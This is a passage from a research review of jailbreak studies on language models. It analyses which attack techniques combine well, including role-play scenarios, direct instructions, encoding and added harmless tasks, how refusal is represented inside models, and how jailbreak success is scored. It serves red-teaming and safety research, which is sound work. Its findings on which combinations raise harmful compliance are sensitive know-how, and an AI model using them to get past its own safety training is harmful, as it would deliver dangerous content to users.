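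Bugnot and colleagues built each pair by applying one technique to the request and the second to the result. Each pair had to pass two tests. First, both techniques had to still be present in the final prompt. They checked this with a separate language-model classifier for each technique and excluded pairs that kept both techniques less often than the median, which for DeepSeek was 134 of the 520 requests. Second, the pair had to succeed more often than either technique alone.

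Only 5% to 14% of the 132 pairs (about 7 to 18) passed both tests, depending on the model. No pair improved results on all three models. Several pairs that ended with example exchanges, for instance, passed on DeepSeek and GPT-3.5 but not on GPT-4.

Bugnot and colleagues report that pairs ending in a fictional scenario did worse than the fictional scenario alone. One table in their paper seems to contradict this, because in it they mark false claims followed by a fictional scenario as a gain on every model. The table probably compares each pair only with its first technique.

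### How one rewriting step undoes another

A pair of techniques can fail because applying the second removes the first. Bugnot and colleagues give the example of encoding followed by paraphrase, where both techniques rarely remain in the prompt. A model that paraphrases an encoded request may decode it and leave an ordinary paraphrase. Techniques that change a prompt's argument rather than its form remained more often. When one of the two techniques was making false claims about what is acceptable, both were still present in about 420 of the 520 prompts on average.

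Two techniques can also work badly together even when both survive in the prompt. Bugnot and colleagues combined instructions to disregard earlier rules with scrambling, translation, encoding or paraphrase. Both techniques survived in an average of 338 prompts, but the attacks succeeded only 0.76% of the time. Used alone, those four techniques succeeded about 5% of the time on average across the three models, so the added instructions seem to have made them less effective. Perhaps such instructions are a familiar sign of a jailbreak and trigger refusals.

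Whether a combination improves on a single technique depends on which of its components it is compared with. Adding the fictional scenario after a weak technique usually raised success well above the weak technique's own rate, but the pair still did worse than the fictional scenario alone. This was generally true in the reverse order too, so an attacker already using the fictional scenario would lose success by adding a weak technique.

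If a pair of techniques succeeds less often than the stronger one alone, the additive formula also gives a negative interaction, meaning interference, as long as the weaker technique alone succeeds at least as often as the plain request.

In their discussion, Bugnot and colleagues describe the fictional scenario as an amplifier that produces synergistic gains, but in their results, most of those gains come from how well the scenario works alone. They also give a fictional scenario followed by false claims as an example of synergy, although they had found that pairs starting with a fictional scenario generally did worse than the scenario alone.

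### Weak points in the comparison

The second test can favour pairs because it excludes failed rewrites for pairs but not for single techniques. Suppose rewriting applies a technique successfully in 80% of prompts, and the attack succeeds on 15% of those and none of the rest. The technique's measured success rate is then 12%. Pairing it with a second technique that adds nothing can still raise the measured rate to 15%, because the failed rewrites are no longer counted.

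The classifiers used to check for survival also make errors, matching human labels about 92% of the time on 266 prompts. If errors on the two techniques in a pair were independent, about one prompt in six would have at least one wrong label. All 266 prompts came from the same harmful request, so accuracy could differ on the other requests.

Some of the narrow wins may also be luck, and the paper reports no significance tests to rule that out. Suppose a single technique succeeds on 10% of 520 prompts and a pair has 134 surviving prompts. The pair would need to lead by about 6 percentage points to make chance an unlikely explanation, but under the paper's rule any lead counts as a win.

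Luck could also explain why no pair won on all three models. If wins were random and independent across models, at the rates observed, the expected number of pairs winning on all three would be less than one. Real gains specific to one model would produce the same pattern, so the result doesn't establish the paper's suggestion that the gains depend on how each model was trained.

Most of these problems make it easier for a pair to pass, so the few gains are more doubtful than the many failures. Excluding pairs below the median makes it harder to pass, since it rules out about half of them whatever their success rate. Even among the roughly 66 pairs that remained for each model, only about 11% to 27% passed.

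The choice of models also limits these findings. Bugnot and colleagues chose models that refused plain requests but weren't strict enough to block every weak technique. Both OpenAI models date from 2023. A newer model might resist the fictional scenario much better, and different techniques could then combine well.

### Why the role-play components behaved differently

In the experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues, all three pairs of role-play components would have easily passed the second test, since each scored 24 to 39 points higher than the better of its two components alone. The two studies' results therefore differ by more than the choice of baseline can explain.

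The most obvious difference is how the researchers combined the parts. Chowdhury and colleagues used fixed segments of text, so adding a scenario couldn't erase the persona. In the 132-pair study, each step rewrote the whole prompt, so adding a technique could change or remove what was already there.

The two teams also chose their components differently. Chowdhury and colleagues based their four wrappers on ideas from earlier jailbreaks and wrote the segments of each wrapper to fit together. Bugnot and colleagues tested every pair of techniques, including many that an experienced attacker would have no reason to combine. A few deliberate combinations can therefore have a high success rate even if the rate across all possible combinations is low.

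The studies also differ in what they count as a single component. The scenario segment alone raised harmful compliance by only about 5 points, while the fictional scenario in the 132-pair study succeeded 47% to 70% of the time. That fictional scenario was a complete rewrite that set up a story and told the model what to produce. In this report's terms, it already combined scenario framing with direct instructions, the strongest pair in the role-play experiment. That pair reached 65.8%, within the same range, although the models and some of the requests were different.

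If so, the technique that Bugnot and colleagues treated as a single component already included some of the synergy. Adding another technique to it would be more like adding a third component to the role-play prompt, which raised success by less than adding the second did and lowered it on some models.

Both results can therefore be right. Components that supply different things and don't alter one another can reinforce each other strongly, while automatic rewriting steps applied one after another usually don't. A researcher could test how much the method of combining matters by applying the same techniques to the same requests, once as fixed segments and once as successive rewrites.

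### Counting the parts of successful prompts

Two other studies recorded which techniques appeared together in attacks, but their counts do not establish that more components work better.

In *Exploiting Synergistic Cognitive Biases to Bypass Safety in LLMs*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write jailbreaks that appeal to human cognitive biases, such as deference to authority. They found that some pairs of biases reinforced each other and others interfered. They also report that the number of biases in successful combinations has a long-tailed distribution, in which a few numbers are common and many others are rare.

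The paper's figures instead show how often particular biases and combinations occur. The ten most common combinations made up 26.7% of the successful prompts, and the most common one made up only 6.6%. Eight of the ten contained two biases, and the other two contained three. Larger combinations may also have been common overall, but spread over so many different sets that no single one reached the top ten.

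In an earlier version of the paper, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reported that most of the attack prompts used two to five biases, and took this as evidence that combining biases makes attacks more effective. But these counts don't show the success rate for each number of biases. If the number of biases made no difference and 80% of all attempts used two to five, then 80% of the successful attempts would too.

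The counts also reflect the attacking model's training. About half of its initial training examples combined several biases, and further training then rewarded it for successful attacks. If the model began to produce combinations of certain sizes more often during the later training, those sizes may have worked better, or they may have been easy for it to write.

The student exercise run by Giarrusso and colleagues allows only a rough comparison of success rates, because the students chose their own techniques. The best pair of techniques succeeded in 6 of 20 conversations (30%). Used alone, gradual escalation over several turns succeeded in 12 of 36 conversations (33%) and trigger words in 12 of 41 (29%). A well-known family of prompts that combines fiction with conflicting goals succeeded in 7 of 22 (32%).

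The best single techniques did about as well as the best combinations, but the samples are too small to rule out a real difference. For example, 6 successes in 20 are compatible with an underlying rate from about 12% to 54%.

### More parts or more attempts

An attacker can also try several prompts in turn instead of putting everything into one, which can raise success even if components don't reinforce each other within a prompt. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) tested an automated method that revises its prompt after each failure. With a role-play template, success rose from 19% after one round to 53% after three on Mistral-7B, and from 28% to 61% on the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Different templates worked on different requests, so trying several succeeded on more requests than using one.

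*Intent-Hiding Jailbreaks* (Tian and Tandon, October 2026) used a language model to combine each of 100 harmful requests with one to five harmless tasks, producing 20 prompts per request for each number of tasks. The results are hard to interpret because a request counted as successful at a given number of tasks if any prompt with that many tasks or fewer had worked, so the reported success rate could not fall as tasks were added.

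The table shows results for two versions of Qwen3-4B that have the same number of parameters but different later training. The last column shows the expected results if the added tasks had no effect and every attempt had an independent 3% chance of success.

| Largest prompt included | Attempts per request | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 3% chance per attempt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful request alone | 1 | 3% | 0% | 3% |
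| With one harmless task | 21 | 86% | 35% | 47% |
| With up to five harmless tasks | 101 | 96% | 73% | 95% |

The first added task raised success the most, and later ones raised it much less. Because each new prompt size adds 20 attempts and keeps earlier successes, the total can't fall even if larger prompts work worse. In the hypothetical case, the extra attempts alone would raise success from 47% to 95%.

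Qwen3-4B's jump was to 86%, well above the hypothetical 47%, so repeated attempts at a constant 3% wouldn't explain it. But the first step also introduced a second model that reworded the harmful request, and Tian and Tandon tested the request in its original wording only once. Testing 20 rewordings of each request without added tasks would show how much of the jump came from the wording.

The wording did make a difference in one comparison. Tian and Tandon had two models of different sizes write prompts from the same sets of tasks. Against Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the larger writer's prompts eventually succeeded on 73% of requests and the smaller writer's on 57%. That 16-point gap is larger than the gain from any task added after the second, which was at most 7 points.

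Tian and Tandon also theorized that each harmless task lowers a prompt's average apparent harmfulness. A typical request would need almost nine such tasks to bring that average down to the level of a mix containing 10% harmful requests. Most successes came from much smaller prompts, so lowering the average can't be the whole explanation.

A separate score, from 0 to 1, measured how fully each reply carried out the harmful request. For all six models scored, the average was higher for the plain request than for combined prompts of any size, and for four of them it generally kept falling as more tasks were combined. Mistral-7B answered many of the plain requests, and its average fell from 0.233 for those to 0.106 with one harmless task and 0.061 with five.

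These averages include failed attempts, so they don't show that the successful answers were worse. The score is also noisy. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 had no successful replies to plain requests but averaged 0.098 on them, so the scoring model must have scored some replies above zero that another judge counted as failures. Differences of one or two hundredths between prompt sizes may therefore mean little. The large drop on Mistral-7B is better evidence that a typical prompt with more tasks was less effective, even though the total number of requests reached kept rising.

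### Crossing four components

A search found no experiment that crosses persona, demonstrations, direct instructions and reasoning cues. The closest are those of Chowdhury and colleagues, who tested eight combinations, and Wang and colleagues, who crossed demonstrations with a defender's instructions, not an attacker's.

A full factorial experiment on the four components would need 16 versions of each request, or 32 if the researcher also tested thinking mode on and off. That is feasible, since Chowdhury and colleagues collected more than 58,000 replies for their eight combinations. Getting precise estimates would be harder. With 457 requests, success rates near 50% and independent errors, a two-way interaction calculated from four of the versions would have a margin of error of about ±9 points. The four-way interaction, calculated from all 16 versions, would have a margin of about ±18 points.

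Researchers often save effort by testing only half of the possible combinations. With four components, the usual half-size design can't separate the effect of each component from the three-way interaction among the other three. This matters when three-way interactions are large, as in the role-play experiment, where adding a persona changed the interaction between scenario and instructions from +34.0 points to −3.5. A three-way interaction of that size would shift the estimated effect of the fourth component by about 9 points, which is more than either the persona or the scenario added to a plain request. Researchers would therefore need to test all 16 combinations.

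## Why do components interact inside the model?

Success rates show that a scenario and direct instructions can reinforce each other, but not why. The first explanations, from 2023, focused on how developers train models. Later studies examined what happens inside a model as it reads a prompt.

### Two explanations from training

The competing objectives in *Jailbroken* include predicting text, following instructions and being safe. An instruction about the form of a reply usually looks harmless, and training discourages models from refusing harmless instructions. If the reply then begins cooperatively, a refusal is an unlikely continuation, so text prediction and instruction following both favour answering. To check that the opening mattered, Wei and colleagues changed one attack to ask for a neutral greeting instead of a cooperative opening. Its success rate on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6%,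 close to the 3% for plain requests.

This explanation predicts synergy if a model refuses only when the pressure to refuse is strong enough. Suppose a plain harmful request produces a pressure of 10, and the model refuses at anything above 5. A scenario and a set of instructions each reduce the pressure by 3. Either one alone leaves the pressure at 7, so the model still refuses, but both together lower it to 4, and the model answers. A third component would then make no difference for that request. The role-play experiment roughly followed this pattern, since each component had its largest effect when exactly one other was present.

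Mismatched generalisation could also explain synergy. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* hypothesizes that safety training covers each component but not the combination. If so, synergy should be strongest for unusual combinations and shrink once developers train on them. A combination too difficult for the model to follow should fail, as encoded requests did with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

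In *Jailbroken*, Wei and colleagues encoded the request, the reply, both or neither. On GPT-4, the attack succeeded 3% of the time with neither encoded, 9% with only the request, 6% with only the reply and 34% with both. The last figure is 22 points higher than if the two effects had added together. On Claude, this interaction was 35 points. Each rate comes from only 32 requests, but the gaps are large. Wei and colleagues infer that the text a model has already written helps determine whether it refuses. A readable reply may therefore give the model a second chance to refuse, so encoding only the request achieves little.

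The two explanations predict synergy in many of the same cases, so success rates alone can rarely distinguish between them. Neither predicts which components should interact most. Wei and colleagues also argue that making models larger won't by itself solve either problem, because training would still trade safety against the other objectives, and a more capable model can follow more kinds of prompts that its safety training never covered.

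### The refusal direction

A language model turns each token of a prompt into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Each layer of the model updates that list, using information from the token itself and the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's hidden state to predict the next token. A component can change whether the model refuses only by changing these hidden states.

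In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues looked for the part of the hidden state that controls refusal. They ran a model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the hidden states for each group, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The result is another list of numbers, which can be treated as a direction for moving hidden states. They calculated a direction for each layer at several positions after the instruction, then kept the one that controlled refusal best with the fewest side effects.

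In all 13 open chat models tested, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, adding this direction made the model refuse harmless instructions. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful instructions. Since the prompts stayed the same, the direction must affect refusal, not just correlate with it.

Jailbreak components could interact by each weakening a shared refusal signal a little. Arditi and colleagues found that computer-optimised strings suppress this signal. However, Chowdhury and colleagues cite later work that found several independent refusal directions, so treating the signal as a single direction is probably a simplification.

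### Separate signals for harmfulness and refusal

A model might answer a harmful request because it doesn't recognize the harm, or because it recognizes the harm but doesn't refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. The paper compares hidden states at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after markers that the chat software adds.

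At the end of the request, harmful requests grouped together whether or not the model went on to refuse them. At the end of the prompt, requests grouped by whether the model refused or accepted them, so accepted harmful requests grouped with other accepted requests.

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the harmfulness and refusal directions do different things. They gave the model a harmless request, then asked whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the allowed answers. Pushing the hidden states in the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them in the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The researchers took the second result as evidence that the model's judgement of harm hadn't changed.

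The first result is more convincing than the second, because a push towards refusal would also make the word "No" more likely, so the model might have said it whatever its judgement. In an online exchange about the test, Zhao and colleagues agreed that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by producing the words of a refusal.

They also found that jailbreak prompts weakened the refusal signal overall, but the harmfulness signal stayed strong for some prompts. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three types of successful attack on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and found a different pattern for each. The table shows the signals after the model had read the prompt but before it began to reply.

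| Type of attack | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Persona-based prompt | Strong | Weak |
| Automatic rewriting of the request | Weak | Strong |
| Request disguised as computer code | Weak | Weak |

Both signals became strong again during replies to the first two types of attack and partly recovered during replies to the third. Chua and colleagues suggest that by then it was too late to change the course of the reply. They tested each attack separately, so it is unclear whether components that weaken different signals reinforce each other more than components that weaken the same one.

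The model answered the requests in the second row of the table despite a strong refusal signal. One possible explanation for this puzzling result is that the signal was measured in Llama's late layers, around layer 27 of 32, where the harmfulness and refusal directions are nearly unrelated and therefore easy to tell apart. Around layer 12, the two directions are closely aligned. If the middle layers determine whether the model refuses, signals from the late layers may be poor evidence of the cause.

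### Measuring what role play weakens

Chowdhury and colleagues tracked how a model represents the difference between harmful and benign requests inside a role-play prompt. They gave the model each harmful request and a matched benign one, both in plain form and inside the role-play wrapper. They recorded hidden states over the words of the request and over the markers that introduce the model's answer, which are the last tokens the model processes before it starts writing.

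In each place, they averaged the states for the harmful requests and subtracted the average for the benign ones. Call the resulting difference *p* for plain prompts and *w* for wrapped prompts. A projection score shows how much of *p* is left in *w*:

score = (*w* · *p*) / (*p* · *p*)

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. A score of 1 means the original difference is still at full strength, and a score of 0 means none of it is left in the original direction. With lists of only two numbers, if *p* is (4, 0) and *w* is (1, 3), the score is 4/16, or 0.25. The wrapped difference is still fairly large here, but most of it points in a different direction.

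The last step split the harmful requests that the model refused in plain form into two groups: those where the wrapper reversed the refusal and those where it did not. The table gives average scores over the last quarter of each model's layers.

| Model and requests | At the request, refusal reversed | At the start of the answer, refusal reversed | At the start of the answer, refusal held |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
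| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B, AdvBench | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AdvBench | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Gemma-2-9B, HarmBench | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HarmBench | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

When role play reversed a refusal, the model's internal distinction between harmful and benign requests stayed strong at the request but was weak where the answer began. Chowdhury and colleagues call this safety-relay attenuation. The "relay" is a proposed link through which this distinction affects whether the model refuses.

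Even when the model still refused, the score at the start of the answer was only 0.26 to 0.40. Wrapping a request therefore removes most of the original difference whether or not the model refuses, and refusal depends on what remains. Consistent with this, the historical wrapper left the most refusals on AdvBench in Llama and Gemma and also had the highest score at the start of the answer, although four wrappers are too few to establish a trend.

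A low score can mean that the difference has shrunk or changed direction. Both happened, but shrinking was the more consistent sign of a reversed refusal. In all 20 comparisons between reversed and held refusals, the difference had shrunk more for the reversed refusals. In 13 of them, it had also moved further from its original direction for the reversed refusals.

Some groups were very small. Llama, for example, still refused only four of the AdvBench requests with the academic wrapper. Chowdhury and colleagues repeated the comparison without the smallest groups and with a common reference for *p*, and the gap between held and reversed refusals remained.

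The contrast between the two places in the prompt is harder to interpret. A model processes text from left to right, so instructions that come after the request can't change the request's hidden states. This guarantees part of the high score at the request. For Llama and Qwen, the plain prompts also included a standard system message that the wrapped prompts lacked. Gemma had no system message in either case and showed the same pattern, so the message probably doesn't explain the pattern.

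The pattern also appeared in Llama-3.1-70B and with program-generated role-play prompts. In Qwen3-14B with thinking mode on, it appeared before the model had written any reasoning. Thinking mode didn't give much protection. With the complete wrappers, harmful compliance on AdvBench was 97.4% with thinking off and 91.1% with it on, and compliance on HarmBench was about 88% in both modes.

### Edits that restore refusal

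The scores show only that weaker differences are correlated with reversed refusals. To test for a cause, Chowdhury and colleagues added the missing difference, *p* − *w*, to the hidden states at the start of the answer without changing the prompt. With the best setting for each wrapper, Llama refused every request whose refusal the wrapper had reversed. In Gemma and Qwen2.5, the best settings brought the refusal rate to between 71% and 100%. The opposite edit, applied to plain prompts, weakened refusal.

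These results are best cases, because the same requests were used to build the edit, choose its settings and measure its effect. The effect also depended on context. In Qwen3, the edit restored nearly all refusals of AdvBench requests in the security-exercise and historical wrappers but almost none in the military wrapper.

A second set of edits targeted one component each and used separate requests for building and testing. Each edit moved the hidden states from their average with the component towards their average without it. If a component works by changing those states, the edit should undo some of its effect. The table shows the change in harmful compliance on 258 AdvBench requests, averaged over two wrappers and two layers.

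| Component the edit counteracts | Other components in the prompt | Llama | Gemma | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Scenario | Instructions | −54.5 | −71.7 | −36.5 | −13.2 |
| Scenario | Instructions and persona | −14.1 | −68.1 | −10.1 | +0.4 |
| Instructions | Scenario | −29.4 | −33.1 | −10.9 | −35.0 |
| Instructions | Scenario and persona | +1.6 | −10.4 | −4.1 | +2.6 |
| Persona | Scenario and instructions | −3.7 | −16.1 | +0.5 | +0.2 |

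When the prompt had no persona, internal edits that counteracted either the scenario or the instructions reduced harmful compliance in all four models. Such edits usually had much less effect when a persona was present. The effect of an internal edit therefore depends on the rest of the prompt, as does the effect of adding a component's text.

However, the edits don't account for the text's full effect. In the role-play experiment, removing the instructions from the complete prompt lowered harmful compliance by about 30 points. Leaving them in and counteracting them internally lowered it by about 10 points in Gemma, 4 in Qwen2.5 and not at all in Llama or Qwen3. The two experiments used different mixes of requests and wrappers, but the gap suggests that some of the effect passes through internal states that the edit didn't change.

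Restoring refusal also made the models refuse more benign requests. Without a persona, the scenario edit raised these refusals by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma, compared with 13.9 in Qwen2.5 and 0.3 in Qwen3. An edit that makes a model refuse nearly everything shows that the state influences refusal, but it doesn't restore the model's ability to tell harmful requests from benign ones.

The average for Llama combines very different results from the two layers. At layer 13, the scenario edit cut harmful compliance by 71 to 91 points and raised benign refusals by about 66 points. At layer 12, it cut harmful compliance by 25 to 31 points and raised benign refusals by only about one point, so a weaker edit may be more selective.

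Refusals were sometimes more useful than the replies they replaced. When benign requests were placed in the military wrapper, the edit made Gemma refuse nearly all of them, yet the share of replies with useful help rose from 9% to about 44%. Most of the original replies were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant, while many of the refusals offered a safe alternative.

### Separate sites for scenario and instructions

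Each layer of a model has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each token separately. Chowdhury and colleagues looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that carry the effects of the scenario and the instructions. They ran the same request with and without a prompt component, then copied the output of one part of the model from the run without the component into the run with it.

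The scenario and the instructions depended on different parts of the model. For the scenario, replacing the output of three attention heads in layer 15 cut harmful compliance by 56.2 points. For the instructions, replacing the output of the feed-forward network in layer 10 cut it by 33.3 points, and replacing the output of three heads in layer 12 cut it by 29.5. Replacing random groups of heads from the same layers had no such effect, except for one group that included one of the selected scenario heads.

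Unlike the broader edits, these replacements raised the refusal rate for benign requests by less than one point. But 57% of the model's replies to the wrapped benign requests were already repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant before the edit, so the small change doesn't show that the model stayed helpful.

Judging errors are unlikely to explain the largest effect, because at least 145 of the 516 labels in the scenario comparison would have to be wrong to remove it. However, 230 of the 258 test requests had already been used in earlier analyses that could have influenced which parts of the model the researchers examined, so the requests were less independent than they appear.

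These experiments show that particular states and parts of the model influence refusal in the prompts tested, but they don't fully explain how a component changes the answer. Copying the scenario heads' output into a prompt without a scenario raised harmful compliance by only 20.5 points, and doing the same with the instruction heads raised it by 1.2. The heads matter when the rest of the component is present, but they can't reproduce its full effect alone.

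Attempts to find the next step in the route also failed. In a test on 32 requests, replacing the output of both instruction sites cut harmful compliance by 53.1 points. Their separate effects add up to 75.0 points, so the sites seem to overlap. But keeping the heads at their original output didn't weaken the feed-forward network's effect, which suggests the network doesn't work through them.

Chowdhury and colleagues also tested whether the scenario heads track the difference between instructions to carry out an activity and instructions to analyse it. Swapping the heads' output between the two kinds of prompt had large effects. But swapping it between different wordings of the analysis prompt also changed the results, in one case by 25 points, so the heads may be responding to wording.

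The projection scores in the table also need careful interpretation because they come from the last quarter of the layers and may reflect an outcome that earlier layers have mostly determined. In the search for sites, the influential ones were all in layers 10 to 15. Replacing the scenario's or the instructions' output in layers 27 and 28 never reduced harmful compliance by more than about three points.

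Separate sites are consistent with the idea that a scenario and instructions each reduce the pressure to refuse separately. Chowdhury and colleagues can't confirm this because they reported the projection score only for complete wrappers. A direct test would measure the score for all eight combinations of components. If combining components lowered the score by the sum of their separate effects but raised harmful compliance by much more than the sum, the interaction would come from a threshold near the end of the process. If the score fell by more than the sum, the components would be interacting earlier in the model.

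All of these measurements come from open models, because researchers need access to a model's internal states. The detailed search for sites covers one model with eight billion parameters, one wrapper and requests from AdvBench. Frontier models may refuse through different mechanisms, especially if their training rewards safe replies instead of refusals.

### When a model reasons first

When a model reasons before answering, its refusal can depend partly on the written reasoning. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond a Single Direction*, using an eight-billion-parameter reasoning model and 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. They pushed the model's hidden states away from refusal, changed its reasoning, or did both.

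The model answered 39% of the requests with altered hidden states and its original reasoning. It answered 48% with unaltered hidden states and reasoning written under the altered ones. With both changes, it answered 94%. Adding the separate effects predicts 87%, and with 100 requests, the seven-point difference could easily be chance. The hidden states and the reasoning therefore seem to contribute to refusal largely separately, at least in this model.

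When Yang and colleagues changed the hidden states and removed the reasoning, the model answered 70% of requests, compared with 39% when the original reasoning stayed in place. The original reasoning was helping to maintain the refusal. An account of how components interact in a reasoning model therefore has to include their effects on both the reasoning and the state before it.

### One weakness or several

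The three patterns in *HARC* and the separate sites in Llama suggest that jailbreak components act in different ways. They could still all weaken the same refusal signal, but by different routes. If weakening that signal were all that mattered, components would be largely interchangeable, and any two that weakened it enough would succeed together.

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) looked for a shared cause by asking when a jailbreak that works on one model also works on another. They tested 33 jailbreak techniques on 20 open models, applying each technique to 313 harmful requests and collecting ten replies to every prompt. They also measured how similarly each pair of models represents harmless prompts by checking how often both placed the same prompts close together.

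When two models had similar representations, the prompts that worked best on one reliably succeeded on the other. This held for every highly similar pair, although some dissimilar pairs also shared vulnerabilities. The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

Similar models often come from the same developer and may have had the same safety training, which could explain the correlation. Angell and colleagues therefore trained three models to imitate the harmless replies of a model from another family. The models' representations became more alike, and jailbreaks transferred better. Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks succeed partly because of a flaw in how models represent prompts, not only because safety training fails to generalise.

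Good evidence links similar representations to shared vulnerability, but it doesn't count strongly against mismatched generalisation. How far safety training carries over to a new prompt depends on which other prompts the model represents similarly, so two models with similar representations could have the same gaps in their safety training. Angell and colleagues didn't compare combinations with their separate parts, so it remains open whether similar models also share the same interactions between components.

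## Does a successful combination yield capable answers?

Researchers who study jailbreak components usually count refusals or harmful answers, but neither measures whether an answer is useful to the person asking. In the role-play experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues, two pairs of components had about the same refusal rate but differed by 15 points in harmful compliance. A reply that a judge labels harmful can still be incomplete or wrong.

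### Replies that neither refuse nor help

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*, tested five attacks on four models with 200 AdvBench requests. They classified each reply as a refusal, irrelevant, too vague or fragmentary to use, incorrect, or successful. On average, 70.0% of replies contained none of the usual refusal phrases, but human raters judged only 11.1% successful. The gap was widest for an attack that turned the request into a programming task. On Vicuna-7B, 94% of replies to this attack contained none of the refusal phrases and 2% were successful.

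Many of the failures were too vague to use, while factual errors were rare. The most heavily disguised requests drew fewer refusals but more irrelevant and unhelpful replies.

A more elaborate prompt can lower the quality of an answer in several ways. Rewriting the request can change its meaning. Liu and colleagues saw a request about stealing sensitive information become one about ordinary theft. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also reports that models willingly answered questions that had drifted from the original. The model can also misunderstand the task. When Nguyen and colleagues translated 50 requests into less common languages, 31 of the final replies from Vicuna-7B only translated the request back into English.

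Huang and colleagues found that smaller models sometimes had lower attack success rates than larger ones because they couldn't follow complicated prompts, so a low rate can reflect inability rather than safety. Liu and colleagues argue that irrelevant material in a prompt draws the model's attention away from the request, so the model answers it only briefly.

Placing a persona, scenario or set of instructions around an unchanged request avoids the drift in meaning that comes from rewriting it, but the reply can still fill up with story or role play.

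### Scoring refusal and quality together

The best-known score that takes quality into account comes from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. They had tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate on GPT-4 for an attack that only translated the request, and found that most of the replies were empty or incoherent. Their method has a language model decide whether a reply is a refusal, then rate how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, it calculates

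score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal therefore scores zero. A reply rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or 0.625.

Souly and colleagues compared the scores with the median ratings of five people on 1,361 replies. The average error was 0.077. The scores were 0.012 too high on average, compared with 0.484 too high for a method that searches for refusal phrases.

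Scoring the quality of answers can reverse which of two attacks appears more successful. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, the translation attack succeeded 96.0% of the time and persuasion 62.0% when success was judged by checking for refusal phrases. When a language model applied the StrongREJECT criteria instead, translation fell to 2.7% and persuasion to 52.7%.

An average StrongREJECT score is harder to interpret than a score for one reply, because 0.5 could mean perfect answers to half the requests and refusals of the rest, or mediocre answers to all of them. Researchers need to see the refusal rate and the quality of the remaining answers separately to learn what a component does. The score also rewards answers that a language model finds convincing, and these may not be correct. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, StrongREJECT classified 21.1% of attacks as successful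 on average, nearly twice the percentage from human evaluation.

### Newer scoring methods

*JADES* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2025) breaks a request into up to five weighted sub-questions and scores the relevant sentences of the reply on each. In one example, a reply scored 0.25 on a sub-question with a weight of 0.45 and zero on the other two. Its total was about 0.11, below the 0.25 required for even a partial success.

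When Chu and colleagues rescored five older attacks, the success rate of one on GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 93% to 69%. For every attack and model with more than a few successes, at most a quarter of those successes were complete answers, and the rest were partial. The scoring method identified only 69 of 117 replies that people had labelled complete. If it missed the same proportion in the rescoring, the true share of complete answers could be as high as about 40%, and most successes would still be partial.

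An optional step checks individual facts, because a reply can look complete but contain a wrong quantity or material. On 200 replies to questions with reference answers from Wikipedia, this step raised accuracy by more than 10 points, to 97%.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six scoring methods on two sets of human-labelled replies. JADES agreed with the human labels most often, on 92.3% of replies in the first set and 95.2% in the second, followed by StrongREJECT with 89.5% and 93.0%. The second set, from Huang and colleagues, contains 330 GPT-4o-mini replies with no refusal phrases, of which people had labelled only 73 as successes.

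Huang and colleagues reported that StrongREJECT found only about a quarter of the successes in that set. Mu's figures imply that it found about 65 of the 73. Mu used a different judge model, which may explain much of the difference.

### The jailbreak tax

A quality score doesn't show how good the answer would have been without the jailbreak, since the model normally refuses the plain request. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) solved this by making models refuse questions with known answers. They used multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, school mathematics problems and competition mathematics.

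They made Llama 3.1 models refuse these subjects, either with a system prompt or with fine-tuning. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school mathematics problems to mention things like bombs or drug trafficking, which triggered the model's own safety training. Another version mentioned unicorns and magic potions instead, to check whether strange wording alone caused mistakes.

The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that the model loses:

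tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

Accuracy after the jailbreak counts only questions the model answered, so refusals don't affect it directly. If a model normally gets 90% of questions right but only 45% of those it answers after the jailbreak, the tax is 50%.

Attacks in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt reduced accuracy the most, by up to 92% on mathematics. Llama-3.1-70B normally solved 93.9% of the school problems, so a relative loss of 91% would leave it solving about 8%. On the hardest competition problems, one rewriting attack reduced the same model's accuracy by more than 80%, and another rewriting attack and a translation attack each reduced it by more than 40%.

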